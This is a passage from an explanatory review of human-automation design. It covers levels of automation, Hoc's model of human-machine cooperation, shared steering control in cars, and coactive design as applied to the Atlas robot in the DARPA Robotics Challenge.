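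They also accepted full automation of risky decisions where no one has to step in, as on a driverless train. Designs are difficult when they leave decisions to the machine but still rely on a person to take over if it fails, as Bainbridge had warned.

For future air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information. They set a high upper limit on automating decisions where the risk is low, and a much lower limit where the risk is high.

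### Stages that overlap

The procedure assumes that designers can tell the four stages apart. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their account of human information processing was simplified and that the stages overlap in practice.

The overlap is greatest between acquisition and analysis. Software that lists urgent aircraft first must already have worked out which ones are urgent. Filtering also affects the decision, because a controller is unlikely to move an aircraft that is not on the screen. Experienced operators may also recognise a situation and respond at once, without comparing options. Jamieson and Skraaning write in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that even David Kaber, who defends levels of automation, accepts that models based on information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do.

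The stages can be useful for describing a machine's output even if people do not think in stages. For example, a designer has to decide whether a controller's screen will show a predicted conflict or recommend a turn. A controller who sees only the prediction still has to think of a manoeuvre, and may notice in doing so that the prediction is wrong, whereas one who sees a recommendation can simply agree to it. This difference does not depend on any theory of the mind. The distinction between acquisition and analysis is much harder to draw and seems to matter less.

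### Levels that do not form a ladder

The scale from 1 to 10 measures different things at different levels, although the numbering makes each level look more automated than the one below it. From level 1 to level 4, the computer contributes more and more to finding and choosing an option. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission to act. From level 7 upwards, the main difference is how much the computer tells the person, and at level 10 the computer also chooses whether to do the job at all.

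Some neighbouring levels are hard to rank. A level 9 computer that reports every serious event may keep its operator better informed than a level 8 computer whose operator forgets to ask. At level 6, the operator's control depends heavily on the time allowed for a veto. An operator with ten minutes has almost as much control as at level 5, while one with half a second has hardly more than at level 7.

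Some systems are hard to place on the scale. Sheridan and his colleagues distinguished trading control, in which the person hands a task over to the computer, from sharing control, in which both work on the same task at the same time. A car shares control when it adds a light force to the steering wheel while the driver steers. Neither the car nor the driver proposes an action for the other to approve, so the levels don't describe this arrangement well.

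Profiles raise another problem of order. Write a profile as four levels, $a=(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)$, and another as $b=(b_1,b_2,b_3,b_4)$. System $a$ is clearly more automated than $b$ if

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every stage } i, \text{ and } a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one}$$

Neither of the two air traffic control systems is more automated overall, because the information aids have a higher level of automation for acquisition and analysis, while the hand-off has a higher level for action.

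Wickens, who developed the 2000 model with two colleagues, dealt with this by using the degree of automation, which rises with both higher levels and later stages, so a system that recommends a turn has a higher degree than one that only predicts the conflict. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

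We can compare many designs by their degree of automation, but we can't compare the information aids with the hand-off this way without deciding how much extra analysis is worth a given amount of extra action. People's responses may also change abruptly as the degree rises. Kaber (2019) noted in a set of slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, that Wickens wanted the model revised to account for such changes. For example, going from recommending an action to taking it might matter more than several smaller steps before it.

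### One level for a whole system

People often describe an entire aircraft or vehicle as having a single level of automation. In 2013, a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had tried and abandoned policies that defined these levels as a simple hierarchy. In Jamieson and Skraaning's account, experience led the airlines to conclude that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, a display that shows them how to steer, in many ways. The airlines then let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

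Jamieson and Skraaning had encountered the same difficulty in industrial plants. Controllers, safety devices and automatic procedures all operate at the same time there, and ranking one combination above another was largely guesswork.

Even a simple machine can operate at several levels of automation at once. In Brooks's system, the operator alone chose which nut to remove. The arm then checked after each turn whether the nut was free and, if it wasn't, turned it again without the operator's approval. The choice of nut is at level 1 and the choice to turn again is at level 7 or above, so the level of "removing a nut" depends on which decision is meant.

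This is a good argument against giving a system a single number, but it is weak against the two original proposals. Sheridan and Verplank's table described a single elementary step in a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each type of automation its own level, which could change during operation. Much of the trouble comes from people applying the scale to something larger than it was designed to describe.

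Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this defence. They wrote that researchers could use a separate scale for each stage and each function, and let the levels vary with the circumstances, but would then risk describing one unique case after another and losing the general predictions that designers want. An aircraft with five automated functions, each with four stages, would need 20 ratings, and a new set whenever the pilot switched something on or off. A designer can manage that for a few critical functions, but it would be hard to find enough experiments to show how each combination affects the crew.

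### Evidence for choosing a level

The third step of the procedure requires evidence of how each level affects people. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that this evidence is largely missing for complex work. They re-examined the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues and found that only four had participants who were not students. One of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise.

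Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four studies with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator. The five studies showed no consistent pattern: more automation went with worse routine performance in one, better routine performance in another, and no clear effect on it in the other three. In the simulator experiment, the operators' situation awareness rose with the level of automation, the opposite of what the usual warnings would suggest. Five studies of such different work can't rule out a general pattern, but they give designers of power stations or cockpits a reason to run their own tests instead of relying on a table of expected effects.

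Kaber proposes describing the levels in more detail, including their likely effects on workload, awareness and performance during normal operation and failures. He also argues that designers should not discard levels before they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will improve the predictions, and they reject the idea that researchers should keep a theory because they have no replacement. Endsley takes a middle position. According to Kaber, she finds levels useful but treats them as one variable in a broader model that also covers the interface and how people interact with the system.

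Sheridan has claimed less for levels of automation than many people who use them. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he answered the criticism that the levels do not help designers by saying that the original work was never intended to guide design. He also doubted that allocating functions could become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error, according to a comment EE World quoted in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

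Kaber's slides suggest that designers could use levels of automation early on, to list feasible divisions of work and estimate their effects. Once a prototype exists, they would turn to methods that examine how people and the machine actually work together.

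## Cooperation as the management of interference

A level of automation describes how much of the work a machine does, but not how the machine's work can hinder or help the person's. Jean-Michel Hoc built his account of human-machine cooperation around these effects in papers published in 2000 and 2001.

### From interaction to cooperation

Research on how people use computers had grown quickly since the 1960s. Most of it dealt with office work, programming and design, and aimed to make interfaces friendly and easy to understand. Hoc pointed out that these situations were mainly static.

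By 2000, computers were also acting on dynamic situations in aircraft, industrial plants and stock exchanges. Hoc argued that designers must leave both the person and the machine some freedom to adapt to unforeseen events.

But two parties who are both free to adapt can upset each other's plans. Suppose an air traffic controller plans to turn an aircraft left in two minutes to make room for another. Meanwhile, software dealing with a different conflict turns the same aircraft right. Each decision is sensible on its own. A clearer display would help, but someone still has to notice that the two plans clash and change one of them.

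### Two minimal conditions

In Hoc's definition, two agents (people or machines that act) are cooperating if they meet two conditions:

1. Each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures.
2. Each tries to manage this interference so as to make the other's work easier, or the common task if there is one.

*An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* (Millot and Lemoine, 1998) uses an earlier version of Hoc's definition, in which each agent tries to make the other's activities easier, with no mention of a common task. Neither version requires a common goal, although dictionary definitions usually do. Two drivers merging on a motorway may be going to different cities, but they cooperate for a few seconds if one slows down to open a gap and the other speeds up to fill it.

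The conditions are symmetrical, but Hoc noted that this symmetry can be only partly achieved. A person can guess why a partner has changed course, postpone their own plan and explain what they are doing. Few of the machines Hoc studied could do much of this. Millot and Lemoine also had to allow for the technical limits of artificial agents when they applied the definition to machines. This allowance shouldn't go too far, because if the person could do all the work of managing interference, the definition would cover any badly behaved machine whose operator had learned to work around it.

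A thermostat has a goal in the limited sense that it acts to keep a room at a set temperature. Someone who opens a window for fresh air interferes with this goal, and the thermostat interferes in return by running the heating. It does nothing to manage the interference, so the two are not cooperating. A thermostat that pauses the heating when a sensor detects an open window manages this one effect, so it cooperates a little.

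A plain word processor has no goal that could clash with the writer's, because it does nothing until the writer presses a key. A program with automatic correction does have such a goal, and it interferes with the writing when it keeps "correcting" an unusual surname. It manages the interference if it stops after the writer undoes the change.

Lane-keeping comes closer to Hoc's idea. The system steers towards the centre of the lane, while a driver passing a cyclist wants the car further out for several seconds. If the system keeps pushing just as hard, the two only interfere with each other. If it measures the driver's force on the wheel and eases off, and the driver then lets it steer again, both are managing the interference. Their roles are still only partly symmetrical, because the driver knows about the cyclist, while the system may detect only a force. AI agents can do far more to manage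 interference, though people disagree about whether that makes them partners.

### Four kinds of interference

Hoc distinguished several ways in which one agent's activity can affect another's:

| Kind | What happens | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | One agent's work creates something the other needs | The driver has to reach a road with clear markings before the system can steer |
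| Conflict between goals | One agent's progress hinders the other's | The system steers for the lane centre while the driver makes room for a cyclist |
| Redundancy | Both agents could do the same piece of work | Either the driver or the cruise control could brake for a slower car |
| Mutual control | One agent checks the other's work and reacts to apparent errors | The car warns a driver who is drifting out of the lane |

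Agents manage each kind of interference differently. With a precondition, each agent mostly needs to know when the other is ready. When goals conflict, one agent must give way or both must find another solution. Redundancy is useful when one agent fails, but the agents must settle who acts. Otherwise, a driver may leave the braking to a cruise control that has switched itself off.

Interference can be useful. Designers deliberately introduce mutual control, for example, because a second check catches errors, even though it also interrupts. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* treats mutual control as positive interference and mutual conflict as negative.

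The same signal can help or interfere. A lane warning helps a driver who has stopped paying attention, but it distracts one who has moved over deliberately. The car can distinguish these cases only if it has some evidence of the driver's intentions, such as an indicator light or a firm grip on the wheel.

### Action, planning and long-term models

Managing interference on the spot is only part of cooperation. Hoc described three levels of cooperative activity, which differ in how far they are from the immediate action and how long their results remain useful.

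During cooperation in action, the agents detect or anticipate particular interferences and resolve them over a short period. This often requires them to work out what the other is trying to achieve. A driver cooperates at this level when they feel the wheel pull to the left and realise that the car is following an old road marking.

Cooperation in planning produces and maintains a common frame of reference, which Hoc abbreviated to COFOR. This is the agents' shared understanding of the situation, the goals, the plan and who is doing what. It is broader than situation awareness as Endsley defined it. Two controllers may both know where every aircraft is and where it is heading, yet each assume that the other will deal with a conflict.

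Hoc and Carlier (2002), in *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, had two radar controllers manage heavy traffic together in one sector on a simulator, then analysed what the controllers said to each other. Building and updating a common frame of reference was a crucial part of their cooperation. It also helped them detect and resolve interference implicitly, without discussing each case. For instance, if both know that one of them is going to send an aircraft down, the other can keep the lower altitude free.

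The situation was artificial and both controllers were people, so the experiment can't show that a machine could take part in the same way. Hoc and Carlier used the experiment to specify what a cooperative computer would need to do. Such a computer would have to track the controller's plan as well as the aircraft, and make its own plan known early enough for the controller to object.

The third level, meta-cooperation, develops over a much longer period. The agents build models of themselves and of each other, and settle on ways of communicating. A driver may learn that the lane-keeping system loses the markings in low sun, and take over before that happens. Drivers can also use what they know about themselves, for example by leaving a larger gap late at night if they know they react slowly then.

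Machines can also include a model of their partner. *A shared control driving assistance system* describes a controller that uses a model of how a driver keeps to the lane, along with a model of the car and the road, to reduce conflict between the driver and the system.

Work at the higher levels can save work at the lower ones. Agents with a good common frame run into fewer surprises, and agents who know each other well need less time to build that frame. But the higher-level work is worthwhile only if it saves at least as much work as it takes. Two people carrying a table through a door can manage with a few words, while a crew that will fly together for ten hours has good reason to discuss the plan first.

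### Functions, tasks and roles

Hoc held that people can give a machine functions and tasks, but not roles, because a role carries responsibility. In his view, this is true even of a machine that pursues goals and adjusts to a partner.

Calculating the distance between two aircraft is a function and resolving a particular conflict is a task, but being the controller of a sector is a role. The controller is responsible for everything that happens in the sector, including events that no designer anticipated.

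People who are responsible for a result need some way to influence it. If software resolves conflicts and only reports afterwards, the controller has no influence over how they are resolved. A controller who is still responsible for them may refuse to use the software, or may check everything it does. This is a reasonable response to the division of work, though the manufacturer might attribute it to a dislike of new technology.

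Handing over a whole task is also more demanding than handing over a function, because it works only if the person and the machine divide the work in the same way. A controller may treat three aircraft as a single problem because moving one affects the other two, while the software treats them as two separate pairs. If the software takes over one pair, it breaks up the controller's plan. The controller could instead decide on the plan and have the software calculate and send the instruction for a single turn, which would not require the software to divide up the traffic as the controller does.

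Responsibility for driving a driverless taxi passes to the company that runs it and the people who work there, not to the car or anyone inside it, so the taxi isn't a counterexample to Hoc's claim. The claim depends more on whom institutions can hold to account than on what machines can do. More capable machines wouldn't make the claim false, although they may leave the responsible people with much less to do.

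### Know-how-to-cooperate

Millot and Lemoine turned Hoc's definition into a list of abilities for designers. Know-how is the ability to solve the problems of the job without help. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to manage interference and to make it easier for other agents to reach their goals.

A navigation program may find the fastest route every time and still cooperate poorly with the driver. If it announces an exit during a difficult lane change, it has know-how but little know-how-to-cooperate. It could cooperate better by announcing the exit before the lane change, with no improvement in how it finds routes.

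Millot and Lemoine also asked how the work should be organised. In a vertical structure, one agent, usually the person, is responsible for all the decisions and can ask the other for advice. In a horizontal structure, both have the same rank and can act independently as long as their tasks don't affect each other. When the tasks do affect each other, the agents have to manage the interference. Millot and Lemoine evaluated both structures in air traffic control and concluded that choosing a structure was not enough to produce real cooperation.

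Agents who are able to cooperate may see no reason to. Millot and Vanderhaegen (2008), in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, therefore added a need to cooperate. This need depends on whether an agent has enough know-how for the task and can cope with the workload, and on how motivated the agent is. Motivation includes trust in the partner and self-confidence. An expert with a light workload and little trust in the computer will probably work alone, even if the computer is designed to cooperate.

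In *Human-machine cooperation*, Pacaux-Lemoine uses the term "common work space" for an interface that brings together know-how and know-how-to-cooperate. It shows the state of the process, what each agent is doing and what each intends to do next. It can use sound or touch as well as a screen. The common work space is external to the agents and helps them build and correct their common frame of reference, which is what they understand.

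In 1991 Kjeld Schmidt, who studied cooperative work among people, described three forms of cooperation. Millot and Lemoine drew on them to specify know-how-to-cooperate.

| Form | The agents' abilities | Reason to cooperate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Similar | One agent has too much work | Two controllers split the aircraft in a busy sector |
| Integrative | Different | The task needs both sets of abilities | A computer tracks the aircraft while a controller talks to a pilot who reports smoke |
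| Debative | Similar | Comparing answers may lead to a better one | A doctor and a program read the same scan and go over their differences |

The Fitts list covers only the integrative form. The augmentative and debative forms may still give people and machines a reason to work together, even as machines catch up. Debate helps only if the parties make different mistakes. If a doctor and a program both overlook the same faint shadow, for example, they will agree on the wrong answer.

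### The driver and the car

In *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, Hoc and two co-authors applied this account to driving. They suggested that many of the psychological problems of car automation come from poor communication between the driver and the automation.

*Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety* describes two test-track experiments that show what can go wrong. In the first, a device steered the car to keep it in the centre of the lane while the driver controlled the speed. Drivers had difficulty returning to manual steering where the device could not work. The experimenters suspected complacency but could not confirm it because the drivers had too little experience with the device.

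The device and the drivers also took bends differently, and the two styles interfered with each other. For example, a driver who likes to cut slightly towards the inside of a bend will be uncomfortable in a car that holds the exact centre. The levels of automation do not describe this problem, since two devices at the same level could follow different lines. Hoc's account suggests the more specific remedy of giving the device a model of how its driver takes bends, or telling the driver which line the device will follow.

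The second experiment left the steering to the driver and tested two forms of mutual control. Both activated when the car was more than 60 centimetres from the lane centre, and the experimenters provoked such deviations by blocking the driver's view. In the warning mode, the driver heard a noise on the side the car had drifted towards and felt the wheel shake. In the action suggestion mode, the wheel's movement prompted the driver to turn it back.

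Both modes sometimes helped in critical situations, and the experimenters noticed no harmful effects on cooperation. Drivers differed more in their response to the action suggestion than to the warning. Perhaps some went along with the movement of the wheel while others resisted it. If so, a designer would have to test the action suggestion on a wide range of drivers, because the average result could be good even if some drivers' results were bad.

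### Both hands on the wheel

Shared control takes cooperation in action furthest, because both agents act on the same thing at the same time. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two people carrying a table. Each feels through the table what the other is doing. If a simple wagon replaces one of them, it only bears some of the weight, but a robot that senses obstacles and steers around them shares control. A third person who calls out "turn around" cooperates with the carriers without sharing control in this physical sense.

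When a driver and a car share control of the steering wheel, the driver feels where the system is steering and can follow or resist without switching it off. A warning, by contrast, leaves all the steering to the driver.

How strongly a system should assist steering is partly a question about cooperation. In *Analysis of human-machine cooperation when driving*, Mars, Deroo and Hoc (2014) compared five strengths of steering assistance with no assistance. They also made the road harder to see, with fog or by having drivers block their own view from time to time. They judged the cooperation by how often drivers reversed their steering, how much effort drivers used and the car's position in the lane.

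Relatively weak assistance gave the best cooperation, although drivers may benefit from more when visibility is poor. Stronger assistance did not further improve steering, reduce the need to look at the road, or make drivers like the system more. On this evidence, a designer should start with a light force and increase it only when there is a reason.

The force can vary. Flemisch and colleagues describe a design based on riding a horse. With a "tight rein" the driver has about 80% of the control and the car 20%, and with a "loose rein" the shares are reversed. *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* proposes a system that adjusts the force automatically according to the driver's workload and how well the driver and the system are cooperating.

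Shared control has a clear advantage when the automation suddenly fails. In a simulator experiment that Flemisch's group published in 2008, the steering automation stopped working without warning just before a curve. The drivers who shared control kept the car in the lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

The gains in ordinary driving are smaller. In a simulator experiment by Melman and colleagues in 2017, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106, which could cancel the safety benefit. Reducing the steering force at high speed prevented the increase in speed.

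In an emergency, the driver's part in shared control can be a disadvantage. In 2020, Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated emergencies in which the car had to swerve to avoid a pedestrian. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of such emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, their results imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when the automation steers alone, 55 when it shares control with a strong force and 228 with a weak one.

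So the light force that suited ordinary driving in Mars's experiment could be a bad choice for a sudden swerve. A car could share control most of the time and take over the steering only in the last second before a collision, as automatic braking already does with the brakes. The driver would need to know in advance that the car might do this.

Flemisch and colleagues note that two agents can share control without cooperating enough, for instance if one takes too little account of the other. An example is a lane-keeping system that resists the driver's steering all the way around a cyclist.

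### From cooperation to levels

A designer who adopts Hoc's account will look for conflicts, support a common frame of reference and leave responsible people in control. But the account does not determine how much to automate, such as whether software should only recommend a turn to an air traffic controller or send the instruction directly to the aircraft. The procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues at least produces a set of levels of automation to test.

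Another weakness is that almost any effect of one agent on another counts as interference, so it is hard to think of an observation that would be evidence against the account. It is more useful for finding the cause of a problem, such as the clash over bends, than for predicting how much a design will improve performance.

Pacaux-Lemoine has tried to connect cooperation to levels of automation. Her model combines the authority of people and machines, the level at which they make decisions, and the means they use to allocate tasks and support each other. With Makoto Itoh, she also proposed applying cooperation to all four stages of the work and to three layers of a task, which in driving are navigation, manoeuvres and moment-to-moment control. This gives 12 places where a person and a machine might cooperate. Flemisch and colleagues add a fourth layer that runs across the others, for communication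 about the cooperation itself. *Beyond Levels of Automation* traces this layer to work by Hoc and Lemoine in 1998.

Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and Millot (2017), in *A method for designing levels of automation*, applied the cooperation model to a self-organising swarm of robots. They used it to identify the interactions between the person and the robots, then defined levels of automation to suit the abilities of both in each situation. *Cooperation*, a paper on search and rescue, uses the same model to define four levels of cooperation for a team of people and robots.

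Suppose a designer uses this approach for a robot that searches a damaged building. The operator chooses where to search, because only the operator has heard from witnesses which rooms people were in. The robot controls its own balance, because only it can sense the rubble shifting under its wheels. Both can choose a route, because the operator has the floor plan and the robot can detect which doors are blocked. By comparing their know-how, the designer has settled who makes the first two decisions and now has to examine only the choice of route more closely.

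For that decision, the designer can weigh what cooperation might gain and lose. Pacaux-Lemoine and Vanderhaegen (2013), in *Towards Levels of Cooperation*, proposed doing this with a model of benefits, costs and deficits, where a deficit is the harm if things go wrong. In a simplified form, with all three as positive amounts, the value of letting the robot choose the route is

$$U = p\,(B-C)-(1-p)\,D$$

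where $p$ is the probability that the arrangement works, $B$ the benefit, $C$ the cost of cooperating and $D$ the deficit. Take some invented figures. The robot's choice saves the operator 10 minutes but takes 2 minutes to check, and a robot that gets stuck costs 60 minutes. Then $U$ is positive only if

$$p>\frac{60}{60+8}\approx 0.88$$

If the robot reports early that a route looks doubtful, so that a failure wastes only 20 minutes, the arrangement is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above $20/28$, or about 0.71. The robot's know-how-to-cooperate has made a higher level of automation acceptable at a lower reliability, even though the robot is no better at finding routes.

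This partly answers the objection by showing how cooperation can affect the choice of level. The designer still has to measure the probabilities and costs by testing the robot with its operators. These values may also change from one situation to another. UPHF's *Projet IRL CROSSING*, a French university's page on a doctoral project, criticises automation levels for restricting people and machines to rigid forms of cooperation.

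Interference is harder to manage in larger teams because a team of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interfere with each other. One operator and one robot make a single pair, but two operators and four robots make 15. If every pair had to maintain its own common frame of reference, the team would have little time left for the search. Palanque, in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, observes that research has mainly considered one operator with one automated system, and proposes drawing on studies of how groups of people work together through computers.

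## Designing the dependence between people and machines

Hoc starts from the ways two agents interfere with each other. Another group of researchers starts from what each party needs from the other and divides the work accordingly. Before giving a function to a robot, for instance, they would work out what help it will need and how a person could give it.

### The person and the machine as one system

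In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating a person and a computer that solve problems together as one "joint cognitive system". In this sense, a cognitive system pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and adjust its actions.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods showed what goes wrong when designers think only about the machine. He imagined a computer program that acts as a consultant, whose developers wanted it to give the right answer most of the time. The program determines which data it needs, the user types them in, and the program produces a solution that the user can accept or reject. The person becomes an interface between the machine and its environment, collecting data and catching wrong answers.

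Catching a computer's wrong answers is hard. Users could solve each problem themselves and compare, but then the computer saves them little work. They are also responsible for the outcome, though their only real power is to accept or reject the computer's answer. Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority. He expected some users to reject every answer and others never to dare override the machine. He quoted a complaint about circuit-layout software. When the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to rethink the whole layout because nothing showed why the program had put the other parts where it did.

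Woods wanted designers to judge how well the person and machine perform together, and to start with what people find difficult. For example, operators diagnosing a fault often stick to their first explanation. A program that displays a diagnosis might narrow their thinking further, while one that suggests other possible causes could widen it.

### Joint activity

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, built on Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to examine how people work together. In a joint activity, the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then paste the halves together are only working in parallel.

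One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. If nobody has told her that Bob is relying on her, she may lose him at a traffic light. If Bob takes a wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off.

Klein and colleagues called the agreement that prevents this the Basic Compact. The parties agree, usually without saying so, to be reasonably predictable, to clear up misunderstandings and to tell the others before they drop out. A lane-keeping system that silently switches itself off leaves the driver in Bob's position.

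The parties also need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. It lets a relay runner say "stick" instead of explaining where the next runner should hold out a hand. Klein and colleagues described common ground as something people keep testing and repairing, since two people can wrongly believe they understand each other.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and two co-authors then turned this account into ten challenges for making automation a "team player". In shortened form, the machine should be able to:

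1. keep to a basic compact with the people it works with
2. model what they intend and do
3. act predictably, and predict them
4. take direction
5. make its status and intentions clear
6. notice and interpret their signals
7. negotiate goals
8. plan and act in collaboration with them
9. help manage everyone's attention
10. keep down the cost of coordinating

Few machines in 2004 could do much of this, and a list of abilities still left engineers to work out what to build.

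### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, several of whom worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), tried to close that gap with a method they called coactive design. *Coactive Design* (2014) starts from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity alone. A party that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties deal with these shortfalls and with opportunities to help each other.

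Some of these relationships are hard, meaning the work cannot go ahead without them. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning they help but are not required. A robot that can cross an office alone may still get there sooner if someone tells it that a corridor is blocked. Johnson and colleagues had the impression that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft relationships, but did not test this.

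Support can also create new needs. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles, and the dog then relies on the person to indicate where to go. A designer who adds support therefore has to check what that support itself requires.

Johnson and colleagues reduced the requirements for working together to three, each of which applies in both directions:

- **Observability:** each party can perceive and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
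- **Predictability:** each party acts predictably enough for the other to rely on, and takes the other's likely actions into account.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

They placed eight of the ten challenges under these headings. Clear status, reading signals and managing attention belong to observability. The compact, the models and mutual prediction belong to predictability, while taking direction and negotiating goals belong to directability. They considered collaboration part of the whole approach and did not deal directly with the cost of coordination. The designer needs enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships the system is meant to support, but more is not always better, since an operator who sees everything may miss what matters.

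### Planning a robot's footsteps

IHMC's team used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency to develop robots that could help after disasters. One task was to walk a humanoid robot, Atlas, over rough ground while its operator sat elsewhere.

An interdependence analysis begins with an ordinary breakdown of the task. The designer lists the capacities that each part of the task requires, then rates how well each party could do that part and how much the other could help. Johnson and colleagues used four colours for the ratings. The table below uses words, and its ratings are simplified but consistent with Johnson and colleagues' descriptions of the robot.

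| Capacity needed | Robot does it | Operator's help | Operator does it | Robot's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the ground | Reliably | None possible | Not alone | Necessary |
| Judge where it is safe to step | Not always reliably | Improves reliability | Not always reliably | Improves reliability |
| Place the footsteps | Not always reliably | Improves reliability | Reliably | Saves time |
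| Take the steps and balance | Not always reliably | None possible | Unable | None possible |

The designer next traces the possible paths through the table, choosing for each row who does the work and whether the other helps. Only the robot can sense the ground directly and keep its balance. In each of the two middle rows, either the robot or the operator can do the work, with or without the other's help. These four options per row give $4\times4=16$ paths. On one path the robot does everything, on another it places the footsteps and the operator corrects them, and on a third the operator places every step.

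The ratings show where each path is fragile. If one party is unreliable, the designer can arrange for the other to help, but if nobody can help, engineers have to improve the machine itself. In the first round of the competition, for example, the operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance because signals between them took at least half a second, far too long to catch a stumble. The team therefore put a great deal of work into making the walking software reliable.

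Suppose the designer chooses the path on which the robot places the steps and the operator corrects them. The requirements for the interface follow:

1. The operator must see the ground and the planned steps on it (observability).
2. The steps must appear before the robot takes them, and the robot must then keep to them (predictability).
3. The operator must be able to stop the robot and move a step, and the robot must continue from the corrected plan (directability).

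IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the team's final report, describes an interface of this kind. It showed the planned footsteps on a three-dimensional map made from laser measurements, coloured by how dangerous each one seemed. The operator could drag a ring at the end of the path to change the robot's destination or the direction it would face. The team's later software lets an operator who sees a misplaced step pause the robot, correct the step and let the robot carry on without starting again.

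If the robot does everything, the designer could leave out the means for an operator to step in, but then the operator could not help if the robot mistook a loose stone for solid ground. If the operator places every step, the robot needs no planner, but walking is slow. In *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022), Calvert, Mishra and colleagues note that operators in the challenge placed or adjusted footsteps by hand, which limited the robots. Their own robot plans its steps as it walks, but they kept an operator interface based on coactive design.

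A machine can also help a person by correcting the plan the person supplies. In *Anticipatory and Adaptive Footstep Streaming* (2025), a person walks on a flat floor and the humanoid robot Nadia follows their steps. The software anticipates the person's steps to reduce the delay and adjusts the robot's steps to uneven ground.

### What the method contributed in the competition

The first round, in 2013, took place in simulation. Twenty-six teams qualified, and each had to complete five versions of each of three tasks: walking over rough ground, connecting a hose and driving a car. IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of the runner-up's 39. It came second in both later rounds, which used real robots.

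DARPA limited communication in the first round to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. IHMC accepted a penalty for using more communication so that the operator could stay involved. The robot still fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. Johnson and colleagues attribute the high score to the team's ability to recover, because the system usually offered another way to do the same thing. When the simulated car ran off the road, the automatic procedure for selecting reverse failed because the robot had slipped out of position. The operator could see this and put the car into reverse by other means.

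In the hose task, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling individual joints, which was clumsier. Three of the five runs would have failed if someone had removed joint control to make savings.

The team's attempt to automate grasping the hose was less successful at first. They recorded a sequence of movements that had worked and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator could no longer check it during the automatic replay. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the sequence and see each movement in advance. When that was not enough, they also let the operator change, repeat or skip a movement. In the competition, the team used about ten such sequences per run. Half of the 50 sequences needed intervention and 8 failed, but the operator recovered every time.

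Johnson and colleagues also credit the method with saving development time, which mattered because they had only nine months to prepare. For example, they never wrote software to recognise the hose, because the operator could point it out.

These results show that a team can build a very good system this way, but not how much the analysis contributed. The teams also differed in their programmers, walking software and practice. IHMC said a major reason for its success was that parts of its software could fail and restart without bringing down the robot. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without their method.

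Analysts also cover only the capacities they think of. In the final round, Atlas fell while stepping down from cinder blocks because its ankle reached the limit of its movement. The team knew that leaning the robot forward would prevent this, but had not realised that this step required it.

### The case against levels

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that levels of automation are a poor starting point for such designs. One reason is that a level depends on where the designer draws the boundaries of the task, so almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. The cars in DARPA's 2007 race through mock city streets, for example, were fully autonomous on the course, but none could go to a shop and fetch groceries.

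They also objected that a level describes what the machine does at one step and leaves out most of what the person does meanwhile. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer announces an action in time for the person to stop it. The person must therefore watch while the computer works, but the elementary steps in the original table do not include stopping an action.

Johnson and colleagues' most practical complaint was that a level of automation does not let a designer predict whether a system will work, so the designer has to build it, try it, build another and compare the two. They contrasted this with an analysis of a small change, in which a computer that used to wait for a request now selects an action as soon as it has found the options. On the scale, the machine has become more autonomous. The analysis lets a designer see, before writing any code, that the person can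 no longer hold back or steer the choice at that point and no longer sees the options.

### The 2018 debate

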